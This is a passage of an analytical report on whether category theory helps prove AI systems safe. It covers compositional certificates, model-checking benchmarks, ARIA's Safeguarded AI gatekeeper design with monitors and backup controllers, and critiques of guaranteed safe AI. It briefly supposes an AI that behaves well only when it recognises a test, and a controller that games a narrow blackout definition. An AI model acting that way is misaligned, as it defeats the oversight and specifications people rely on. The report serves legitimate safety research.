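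### What it takes to compose Lyapunov functions

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace yes-or-no conditions with numbers. They want to establish input-to-state stability, which means roughly that the system settles near its desired state, at a distance that depends on the size of the disturbances. In their framework, a part with state $s$, input $a$ and Lyapunov function $\varphi$ has a certificate of the form

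$$\varphi' \;\le\; -\varphi(s) + \lambda(\varphi(s)) + \alpha(a)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the size of the input, and $\lambda$, called the slack, measures how much of the natural decay something else uses up. Wiring also has a slack, because it feeds one part's output into another. When engineers join parts, the slacks add. The result proves stability only if $\varphi - \lambda(\varphi)$ still rises without limit as $\varphi$ rises, so that some decay remains.

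In the opening example, the parts have no slack and the wiring has a slack of $c^2\varphi$. Subtracting this from the decay $\varphi$ leaves $(1 - c^2)\varphi$, so the test is again the small-gain condition. The slack is a quarter of the decay when the coupling $c$ is 0.5, and four times the decay when $c$ is 2.

The test's result also depends on the choice of certificates. Suppose $x$ influences $y$ with a strength of 2 but $y$ doesn't influence $x$. The joined system is stable because there is no loop, yet the test fails with $x^2$ and $y^2$. It succeeds with $8x^2$ and $y^2$, because the larger function for $x$ decreases by enough to offset the effect on $y$. When each variable influences the other, enlarging one function makes the other connection harder to certify, so rescaling can't make the unstable version pass.

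The theorem also assumes that the functions involved are sufficiently smooth, that the parts agree on the desired state, and that the limit on outside disturbances doesn't depend on what the system is doing. It takes the parts' Lyapunov functions as given, although finding them is often the hardest step. Two related papers don't show how to find Lyapunov functions either. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025) proves that, in a very general setting, a system is stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function, and *Categorical Lyapunov Theory II* (2025) proves the same for systems described by equations of motion instead of by their trajectories.

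Capucci judges a theorem by whether specialists would have wanted it, and his own theorem only partly meets that test. Control theorists already knew how to compose such systems in sequence, as he and Myers acknowledge, and the small-gain condition is standard. The new result is a single rule for every wiring pattern, and it belongs to the double-categorical theory of Libkind and Myers. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work, so nobody has yet measured whether the rule saves engineers effort.

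### Model checking a system in pieces

The clearest measurements come from model checking, in which software examines every state of a formal model to check whether it meets a specification. Many of these models are Markov decision processes (MDPs). In each state of an MDP, someone chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A typical question is how likely a robot is to reach a building's exit if it always makes the best choice. Ordinary tools build the whole model in memory, which becomes impractical at around a hundred million states.

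Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, cut the model into boxes with entrances and exits. A string diagram joins them, with wires running in both directions so that the robot can go back. The difficulty is that the best way through a room depends on what lies beyond it. Suppose one policy leaves a room by the left door 20% of the time and by the right door 70% of the time (otherwise the robot gets stuck), and another policy does so 60% and 20% of the time. If the chance of eventually reaching the exit is 80% from the left door and 30% from the right, the policies succeed with these probabilities:

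$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.37 \qquad 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

The second policy is better. But if the chances beyond the doors are 20% and 70%, the figures become 0.53 and 0.26, and the first policy is better. Which policy is better for a room therefore depends on the chances beyond its doors, and open games have the same problem. The 2023 algorithm deals with this by keeping the results of every policy for a room, except those that another policy matches or beats in every respect.

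The algorithm maximises expected reward, but it can't calculate the expected reward for two boxes in sequence from their separate expected rewards alone, so it also keeps track of the probabilities of getting through them. If $p_1$ is the probability of getting through the first box and $r_1$ is the average reward collected on successful passages (counting failures as zero), and $p_2$ and $r_2$ are the same for the second, the expected reward for both is $p_1 r_2 + r_1 p_2$. With $p_1 = 0.5$, $r_1 = 2$, $p_2 = 0.8$ and $r_2 = 3$, it is $1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1$. Loops need a further formula, which adds up the results of going round zero times, once, twice and so on. The software calculates this sum by solving linear equations.

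Category theory helped Watanabe and colleagues here. They wanted a functor from a category of MDPs to a category of solutions, which required them to pair rewards with probabilities and determined which operations the solutions had to support. They believe their equations for rewards are new, though they say the proofs aren't hard.

They compared their program, CompMDP, with PRISM, an established model checker. CompMDP lets a user "freeze" a box, which means handing it to PRISM whole instead of dividing it further. The benchmarks model sending batches of data packets, patrolling a neighbourhood and running a wholesale business:

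| Benchmark | States | PRISM alone | CompMDP, no freezing | CompMDP, some freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets (four versions) | 250,000 | 56–65 s | over 1,200 s | 1–3 s |
| Patrol5 | 100 million | over 1,200 s | 22 s | 22 s |
| Wholesale5 | 50 million | over 1,200 s | over 1,200 s | 14 s |

These are large gains, but dividing the model as finely as possible made CompMDP far slower than PRISM on the packet models. Much of CompMDP's speed also comes from solving one of a building's many identical rooms and reusing the answer for the rest. On one patrol model, the time rose from 21 seconds to 83 when Watanabe and colleagues kept CompMDP from recognizing some of the rooms as identical. They designed all the benchmarks themselves, and could compare CompMDP with PRISM on only some of them because the others became too large when translated into PRISM's format.

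### Pareto curves instead of every policy

A room can have too many useful policies to keep them all. In *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) instead approximate the room's Pareto curve, which consists of the best available trade-offs between its exits. Their program gives each exit a weight, finds the best policy for those weights, and uses the result to tighten a lower and an upper bound on the curve. It repeats this with other weights until the bounds are close, then replaces the room with a tiny MDP that has one action for each trade-off it kept.

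The program extends Storm, which Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe as a decade-old model checker that excels in performance. The baseline was Storm's own method applied to the whole model, which is a demanding comparison. With the more precise of two settings, the results included:

| Benchmark | States | Whole model | Pareto method |
|---|---|---|---|
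| 100 × 100 one-way grid of dice games | 54 million | 170 s | 7 s |
| 250 × 250 one-way grid of large rooms | 660 million | out of memory | 141 s |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 22 s |
| Chain of 10 large rooms | 110,000 | 1 s | 22 s |
| 100 × 100 two-way grid of small rooms | 850,000 | 19 s | over 900 s |

The chain of 2,000 rooms took no longer than the chain of 10 because of reuse. On the short chain, computing the curves took longer than solving the whole problem directly. The method failed on the two-way grids, whose rooms have four doors, because the curves become hard to approximate when a box has more than three exits.

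Loops can also magnify errors. Suppose that on each attempt, a robot leaves a room by the correct door with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, and returns to the entrance to try again with probability 0.99. The bounds for a single attempt differ by only 0.008, but over repeated attempts the probability of success is between $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$ and $0.009/0.01 = 0.9$, which is almost no information. Feedback makes local guarantees unreliable here, as it did for the two differential equations.

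*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) avoids computing whole curves by working backwards from the goal. If the chances of reaching the goal from the two doors are 80% and 30%, the program needs only the best policy for those weights. It stores the answer and tries to reuse it when similar weights come up. One version took 100 seconds to solve a one-way grid with 21 million states, on which both the whole-model method and the earlier Pareto method failed. The two-way grid of small rooms now took 32 seconds, but the whole-model method needed only 15. Reusing approximate answers often took more time than it saved. The program's error bounds are valid whenever it stops, but Watanabe and colleagues haven't proved that it always stops.

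*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a different kind of specification, such as "with probability 1, the robot keeps returning to its charger forever". The exact probabilities don't matter here, so each box has to record only which sets of exits a policy can reach without getting trapped, and whether it might pass the charger on the way. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of exits, but a second algorithm avoids listing them all and runs in polynomial time.

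This line of research has produced a tool in the report's sense, which has beaten strong rivals in some tests and lost to them in others. It is less clear how much of the work depends on category theory. The 2023 algorithm came from looking for a functor, but the Pareto paper points out that its own definitions and proofs use no category theory. Other researchers can therefore use and improve the faster algorithms without learning category theory.

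The method is also limited to parts that run one after another. Watanabe and colleagues think it suits a robot's sub-tasks better than subsystems that run at the same time, because each box would then need to hold much more information. Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues had already developed an assume-guarantee method for parallel systems without category theory. Their method is less automatic, because people sometimes have to specify what each part can assume about the others.

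### Learning a task in parts

Model checking finds the best policy for a known model, whereas reinforcement learning can find a good policy without a model. Georgios Bakirtzis and colleagues have developed a categorical account of learning tasks in parts. The objects in their category are MDPs, each representing a task, and they join two tasks by gluing them along a shared part, much as StockFlow joins models along a shared stock. They prove results about when tasks fit together and report experiments in which learned skills could be reused for more complex robot-arm tasks. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* cites this work for its treatment of reuse and compositionality.

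By the standard applied to CompMDP, this work consists of theorems about models of tasks, with some supporting experiments on how well an agent learns. A safety proof needs an upper limit on the probability that a particular trained policy will fail, and neither the theorems nor the experiments provide one.

Other researchers have obtained such limits without category theory. If one policy gets a robot through a door with a probability of at least 95%, and a second reaches the goal with a probability of at least 95% from anywhere the first might leave the robot, the two together succeed with a probability of at least 90.25%. In 2023, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues applied this reasoning to neural network policies. Their method splits a specification into a graph of sub-tasks and trains a policy for each, along with a certificate called a supermartingale. For random systems, this is the counterpart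 of a Lyapunov function, and its value falls on average instead of at every step. The method combines the certificates into a guarantee for the whole task. It proves properties of trained networks, but they tested it in a simulated environment with nine rooms, which is far from a proof about a general-purpose AI system.

Capucci and Myers hope to extend their framework to supermartingales, and cite later work that Žikelić co-wrote. This would give them a general theory of how to combine such certificates. Žikelić and colleagues already have a working method for one important way of combining them.

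### Verifying trained networks

Neural network verifiers try to prove that every input in some range leads to an acceptable output. They also work part by part, and they face the same problem of how much information to keep. Suppose $x$ is between 0 and 1, two neurons both copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron bounds it between −1 and 1, because the ranges don't record that the copies are equal. Better verifiers keep linear formulas that relate each neuron to the input, and split hard problems into cases.

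One of these, α,β-CROWN, has won the annual verification competition several times. The competition's benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The properties to be verified concern small changes to particular images, so proving them would not show that VGG-16 is safe in general. The difficulty of proving them depends on the size of those changes and the network's structure, as well as the number of weights. Leading language models are far larger than VGG-16.

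A neural certificate is a neural network that serves as a Lyapunov function or something similar. Researchers train it alongside a controller and then check it with a verifier or another method. In 2023, Songyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a controller and a certificate of input-to-state stability for each part of a larger system, with conditions that allow the certificates to combine into one for the whole. They tested this on lines of vehicles, drone formations and power systems. Their method is close to the use that Capucci and Myers have in mind, but it came three years earlier and did not use category theory.

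Ordinary model checkers can even examine a language model's decisions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the model checker Storm for tasks in which the language model chooses each action from the current state alone. Storm needs only those choices and a formal model of the task, not the language model's weights, so its results hold only for that task and only if the formal model is accurate.

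Category theory does not yet seem to have helped anyone verify a trained network. Nye's guarantees come from how a network is built, while CompMDP and its successors analyse models written by hand. The string-diagram method could probably be adapted to trained networks. Once a network has fixed the action in every state, there are no competing policies to compare, so there would be no need for the Pareto curves that caused most of the trouble on the two-way grids. Each room would need only one table of probabilities, and joining rooms in a row would mean multiplying their tables. Someone would still have to run the network in every state it could reach in each distinct room.

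## The Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

The Safeguarded AI programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a major public investment in the idea that category theory can help prove AI systems safe. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA has since cancelled its machine-learning track, dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The agency remains committed to category theory, but these changes make the programme less likely to show whether that commitment was right.

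### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed the programme and published the first version of the plan in February 2024. Developers usually test an AI model by asking it a set of questions or having skilled users try to make it misbehave. ARIA objected that neither method reveals much about situations nobody tried. It wanted a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition.

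Its solution was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only with proof that its actions will stay within agreed limits. The design has four main elements:

- AI systems help experts write a formal world model of, say, a power grid, and people audit it because every proof depends on it.
- A specification sets a limit on the probability of harm in that model.
- A certificate shows that the AI meets the specification. Another AI can do the hard work of finding the certificate, and nobody has to trust that AI, because a simple program checks the result.
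- A backup controller takes over if verification fails.

ARIA's sample specification counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a storm has a 3% chance of causing a blackout whatever an AI controller does, and the controller's plan has a 0.2% chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened. Only the 0.2% counts toward the limit. If the limit is 0.1%, no valid certificate exists and the backup controller has to run the grid.

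Engineers could certify a controller once, before deployment, or check its decisions as it runs. Checking during operation avoids covering every possible case in advance, which can take too much computation to be practical. ARIA also wanted monitors to compare incoming data with the world model, since a proof about the model provides little assurance once the grid stops behaving as the model predicts.

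A revised version of the plan relaxed the standard of proof to allow estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only as computation grows without limit, provided the method also searches for worst cases. This made the plan more practical, but such an estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount when the computation stops, so it is much weaker than a proven bound.

ARIA planned three areas of work. Tooling teams would build the modelling language, the proof checker and the interfaces. A machine-learning team would train a controller, at least in simulation, that had proven safety limits and outperformed uncertified controllers. Application teams would get an organisation to use such a controller in practice.

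ARIA's larger aim was a political agreement among competitors in AI to use superhuman systems only with guarantees of this kind. It argued that they might agree if the necessary research took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

### The theory projects

ARIA's plan included category theory because a world model may have to combine very different kinds of mathematics. A model of a power grid needs equations for the flow of electricity and a random process for the weather. It may also need an epidemic model if a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. ARIA asked for a "meta-ontology", a language in which people can define and join many kinds of model, and named category theory as the method for this theoretical work. The language also had to handle known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty together, the combination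 that Liell-Cock and Staton studied with their labelled urns.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 are active and seven closed. Nine have explicitly categorical titles:

| Subject | Projects and leaders |
|---|---|
| Joining systems and specifying their behaviour | Double categorical systems theory (David Jaz Myers), a theory of specification languages (Matteo Capucci) |
| Probability | Categorical probability (Sam Staton), string diagrams for probabilistic processes (Fabio Zanasi), a probabilistic logic based on string diagrams (Pawel Sobocinski) |
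| Measuring differences between systems | Monoidal coalgebraic metrics (Filippo Bonchi) |
| Programming and meaning | Categorical programming (Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs), a common semantics based on profunctors, which generalise functors (Nicola Gambino) |
| Philosophy | Philosophical applied category theory (David Corfield) |

Some of the other projects are close to category theory, such as Amar Hadzihasanovic's project on Petri nets. But ARIA also funded different approaches, including Mirco Giacobbe's work on supermartingale certificates and Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory.

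Theory probably received a small share of the £59 million. There seems to be no published total, but the University of Oxford reported £682,000 for Staton's project, £234,000 for a project on certifying AI agents and £85,000 for one on specifying protocols. If these were typical, all 22 projects would cost about £7 million, or an eighth of the budget, though this is only a rough estimate because the three grants differ so much. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts planned funding for the software platform and its interfaces, which are separate from the theory, at £14.2 million.

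### Why ARIA changed the plan

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation through the machine-learning track. In the first phase, up to five teams were to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before those proposals were due.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same trend. Many of the skills that the £18 million was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default". By the time a colleague suggested stopping immediately, Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably not select any team.

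ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. It also widened the toolkit's purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware, and to making teams of AI agents easier to audit. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped the second phase of its cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. It had hoped to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with much less risk than through a general-purpose chatbot. That demonstration made most sense if developers might keep the riskiest models from the public, and ARIA concluded from events that this hypothesis was false.

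The first-phase projects could still finish. One of them, which the University of Oxford (2025) described when the project won funding, uses PRISM to check AI systems that manage business processes. PRISM is the conventional model checker that the previous section compared with CompMDP.

### The May 2026 thesis

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Its new priority was to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The gatekeeper design remains one possible later application, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller share a certificate for their combined behaviour.

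In the thesis, ARIA still bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" for the modelling language. It argues that electronic circuits, Petri nets, string diagrams and programs' syntax trees are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so a single language can represent them. This is true, but it is a restatement by this report's grades. It doesn't show that a common language would be easier to use than several existing languages with translators between them.

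ARIA's most ambitious comparison is with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL. Matching that would require enormous adoption. ARIA hopes that AI agents will be the heaviest users, which could avoid the problem Baez met when people read the textbooks but couldn't apply them. AI agents may learn category theory more readily than epidemiologists do, but someone still has to show that using it improves their work.

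The planned software also depends on much besides category theory. ARIA wants a database that accepts a new claim only with a valid proof, lets many agents work on their own copies, and merges their results by meaning instead of comparing lines of text. ARIA says the database would combine five areas of earlier work: category theory, distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and the internal languages of compilers. If the toolkit succeeds, working out how much each area contributed will take some care.

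### Eight security projects

On 20 May 2026, ARIA invited teams to build important security software and prove its key properties. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attacks by an independent "red team", and one week for reviewing the attacks and choosing the next target. The attacks matter because even a correct proof can rest on an incomplete specification or a wrong assumption about the hardware.

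The technical case for this comes from conventional formal verification. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA expects AI to reduce this effort, and cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which off-the-shelf language models had to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

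In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann added the example of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which used a general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Ammann also pointed to HACMS, an American military research programme (2012 to 2017) that produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers couldn't break. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

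None of these examples relies on applied category theory. Ammann asked applicants to take "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on" and did not ask them to use the programme's categorical tools.

ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million and is still accepting applications. The projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. ARIA's summary doesn't list their proof methods, so it's unclear whether any of them uses categorical tools. Given the examples in the call and the short deadlines, they are more likely to use Lean, Dafny or methods like those behind seL4. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, less than four months after ARIA described its common modelling language as something it still aimed to deliver.

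### What the programme has produced

The programme's theorists have published new mathematics, including Capucci and Myers's theorem on joining Lyapunov functions and Sarkis and Zanasi's diagrams for imprecise probability. The May 2026 thesis's reading list includes Capucci and Myers's paper. The papers contain theorems in this report's sense, but none yet provides a certificate for an AI system in use.

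ARIA had asked the theorists for a single dissertation-length document defining the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. In May 2026, a reference definition was still a goal.

CatColab is the clearest software output of the programme's work on category theory. On the applications side, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a software library and mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described. The team is working with companies to test possible uses. ARIA's account of this work includes no figures for money saved or medicines delivered sooner, and no mention of category theory.

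There seems to be no published demonstration of the full gatekeeper, in which an AI controls a real system under a certificate checked against a formal world model. The original plan called for a proof of concept by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing a power grid or managing a clinical trial. The May thesis still mentions such domains, but the money for new applications has gone to security.

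### Evidence about AI progress and about category theory

ARIA's reasons for changing course mostly concern its forecasts of AI progress. In 2024 it expected to need a dedicated team to teach AI systems to build formal models and find proofs. By late 2025 it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of these skills anyway.

Later results support that judgement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This is strong evidence that AI can do formal verification, but it is not evidence for or against category theory.

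ARIA never gave a failure of the mathematics as a reason for cancelling the tracks, so the cancellations aren't evidence against category theory. The extra £18 million for tooling isn't evidence in its favour either, because it reflects ARIA's judgement that funding a better toolkit would be worth more than funding a specialised AI to use it, and the toolkit includes a lot of ordinary software engineering.

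But the move to cybersecurity weakens the programme as a test of category theory. A common modelling language would be most useful for systems such as power grids, where engineers must combine continuous physics, random weather and software. Much security software can be verified in existing languages, without combining these. The eight projects could therefore succeed completely without showing whether the categorical approach works. ARIA hopes to move on to physical systems as its tools mature and has said it may open another applications call in 2027, but the programme ends that year.

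Dalrymple said ARIA chose security because AI was advancing too fast to wait for slow-moving industries and because results come sooner in information technology. A sceptic might suspect instead that the categorical tools weren't ready for power grids. Both explanations fit the timing, and ARIA has published nothing that would decide between them.

Better AI provers could also make category theory either less useful or more useful. If an AI can easily translate a grid model from one formal language to another and prove the translation correct, engineers have less need for a common language. But ARIA expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will spend more time checking world models and specifications. A language that lets them check a large model one part at a time would then be more useful.

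## Where categorical structure could help a safety specification

The argument for building safety specifications on category theory has five premises:

1. Strong assurance about an AI system requires a specification and a formal world model.
2. No single modelling language covers software, physics, people and neural networks.
3. Translations between modelling languages must preserve meaning, and functors express what this requires.
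4. Engineers can combine certificates for the parts of a system into a certificate for the whole.
5. People can audit the result.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for premise 1. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets a specification relative to a world model. One can accept this without thinking category theory is the right way to write the model or the specification.

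### A limit on blackouts

Suppose an AI controller runs a power grid, and a regulator says it may raise the chance of a blackout in any year by at most 3 percentage points over doing nothing. Let $B_{AI}$ be a blackout with the controller and $B_0$ a blackout without it. The rule has at least two meanings:

$$P(B_{AI}) - P(B_0) \le 0.03 \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(B_{AI} \text{ and not } B_0) \le 0.03$$

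The formula on the left limits the net increase in blackouts. The one on the right limits new blackouts, meaning those that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the grid has a 5% chance of a blackout without the controller. The controller prevents all of those blackouts but has a 5% chance of causing a different one. The net increase is zero, so the controller satisfies the first rule but not the second. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA suggests limiting the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which could mean either rule. Suppose the regulator chooses to limit new blackouts. This rule is stricter, because the net increase cannot exceed the chance of a new blackout.

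The world model has to run the grid twice through the same weather, with and without the controller, to calculate the chance of a new blackout. In a string diagram, one *weather* box feeds a wire that splits and enters both copies of the grid. If the controller is switched off and blackouts depend only on the weather, the two copies behave identically and the chance of a new blackout is zero. If the modeller mistakenly draws two separate *weather* boxes, a storm can hit one copy and miss the other. The chance of a "new" blackout is then $0.05 \times 0.95 = 4.75\%$, so even a controller that does nothing exceeds the limit. Software would accept either diagram because the types match in both, but a reader can see whether the copies share a *weather* box.

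### Adding up the failures

Suppose the controller has two parts: a forecaster, which predicts demand, and a scheduler, which decides which power stations run. Engineers have proved that a new blackout can happen only if one of them fails. In any year, the forecaster fails with probability at most 0.01 and the scheduler with probability at most 0.02. The chance that either fails is then at most

$$0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03$$

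however the failures are related, so the controller just meets the limit. If the failures are independent and have exactly those rates, the chance is $1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.0298$.

Independence makes little difference here but a large one for backups. If a blackout required both parts to fail, its probability would be only 0.0002 if the failures were independent, but could otherwise be as high as 0.01. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this kind of calculation for cars that detect objects with several sensors, and for groups of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. But those failures may not be independent, since fog can blind more than one sensor and models trained on similar data may miss the same attack.

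The scheduler's guarantee may also be conditional, meaning that the scheduler fails with probability at most 0.02 *provided that* the forecast is good. The bound is then $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0298$, without any assumption of independence. Engineers therefore need to know exactly what is guaranteed for each part. They can record this in a typed interface, which here means a declaration of the part's inputs, outputs, assumptions and guarantees.

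| Assumption | What the interface makes explicit | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | The period for each rate, so software can reject 0.02 per month (up to 0.24 per year) | Whether the true rate is 0.02 |
| Forecast quality | The error the forecaster allows and the error the scheduler can tolerate | Whether the forecaster was tested in realistic conditions |
| Independence | Any wire or input that the parts share | A common cause that nobody drew, such as a shared power supply |
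| Doing nothing | A baseline controller to compare with | Whether it is a sensible baseline |
| Blackout | A rule for which outcomes count | Whether the rule covers the harm people care about |

The baseline is easy to get wrong. When the controller is installed, "doing nothing" might mean that human operators carry on as before. A few years later, if the operators have left, it might mean that nobody runs the grid. A blackout would then be almost certain without the AI, so nearly any controller would pass.

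### When engineers need a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide strong assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, they say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even this estimate is optimistic, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the same test. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well only during testing.

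Premise 1 holds for specifications about outcomes, such as blackouts. Without a world model, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. This is still useful, for example to prove that the scheduler never sets a power station's output above its maximum. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that an alternative may be to extract a readable policy from a neural network and prove things about it directly. They suspect this will often be harder, because a policy can be far more complicated than the world it acts in, just as a policy for playing chess well is far more complicated than the rules of chess.

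They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for modelling but weaker evidence for formal proof, because engineers achieved most of the improvement with calculations and safety margins rather than machine-checked certificates.

### Several languages, and translations between them

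ARIA argues that choosing a single modelling language now would limit what engineers could model later. But a probabilistic program can already combine uncertainty, ordinary code and trained neural networks, and Lean can express nearly all of mathematics. Premise 2 is more convincing as a claim about convenience, since power engineers, meteorologists and programmers each have notation and software that suit their work. Corfield (2025), in *Category-theoretic systems theory*, quotes a similar aim for CatColab, that anyone "from citizen to scientist" should be able to contribute in a language they are comfortable with.

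People are hard to model in any formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. For example, if a power grid's customers might use anywhere between 30 and 45 gigawatts, the AI controlling the grid has to be safe across that whole range.

Premise 3 needs a correction, because a functor preserves composition but can lose everything else. For example, one functor sends every model to a category with a single object and a single morphism. It preserves composition perfectly, but the result contains no information about blackouts. A safety proof needs a *sound* translation, in which the simplified model allows for everything the detailed model can do. If $f$ is one step of the detailed model, $g$ is one step of the simplified model, and $a$ turns detailed states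 into simplified ones, Dalrymple and colleagues' condition is

$$f ; a \;\preceq\; a ; g$$

In the simplest case, this means that every result on the left is also possible on the right. Suppose the load on a power line can rise by up to 15 percentage points of its capacity in an hour, and the simplified model records only whether the load is normal (below 80%), high (80% to 100%) or over capacity. A line at 70% can reach 85% within an hour, so the simplified model must allow "normal" to become "high" in one step. It then also allows this change for a line at 50%, which can't reach 80% in an hour. A sound model can therefore produce false alarms, but it includes every danger in the detailed model.

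Causal abstraction uses a condition of the same form, with an equals sign. Category theory makes the resemblance clear, but computer scientists have long used sound simplifications without it. Dalrymple and colleagues also call the idea "reverse simulation".

### Parts without specifications

Some parts of a system have no specification to certify them against. A self-driving car's vision system must recognise pedestrians, and nobody can write a complete formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can still specify that the car as a whole mustn't hit anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by Sanjit Seshia and others that automatically infers a contract for each part from such a specification. Theorems about composition start with parts that already have certificates, so they would be most useful once methods like these had supplied the contracts.

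### Can people audit the result?

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck in producing reliable code with AI is checking the specification, because only the user knows what they meant. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated method found the error by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The corrected specification also requires every element that appears in both lists to be in the result.

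The limit on blackouts has the same gap, because a controller that never does anything always passes. The regulator also needs to require the controller to do something useful, such as lower the cost of electricity.

If experts can miss an error in a two-line specification, premise 5 is doubtful for a model of a national grid. But tools can help. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which finds inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and has the user choose the right one. In a small study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. A similar tool for the grid might show operators two outcomes of a particular storm and have them choose which should count as a violation. Neither method uses category theory, and nobody seems to have tested whether string diagrams help people find errors in specifications.

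### The critics of guaranteed safe AI

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal verification is unlikely to provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. One reason is that "harm" is hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so no test of the photograph alone can show whether it is misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, and that people would still disagree about borderline cases.

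They reply that many useful specifications are narrower, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens. The blackout rule is also narrow, but a system can exploit even a narrow definition. If a blackout means that at least 100,000 customers lose power, a controller could cut off 99,000 every night to save money. Category theory doesn't help with choosing a better definition.

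Dickson's other main objection is that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered the computer's design, not the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Anyone who wants to rely on another organisation's certificate also needs to know whether the machine they are using is the one the proof describes, which ARIA treats as an open problem.

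Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can include the chance of model error in the guarantee. If the model's chance of error at each step is at most $\varepsilon$, a specification proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error each day gives the model a 3.6% chance of failing within a year, which exceeds the regulator's whole allowance of 3%. Monitoring the grid and certifying the controller for a week at a time would help, provided there is a safe backup. Imprecise probability can handle cases where engineers know only a range for $\varepsilon$, but someone still has to justify the range.

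They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prevent them. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the AI might try, using a model that people can read.

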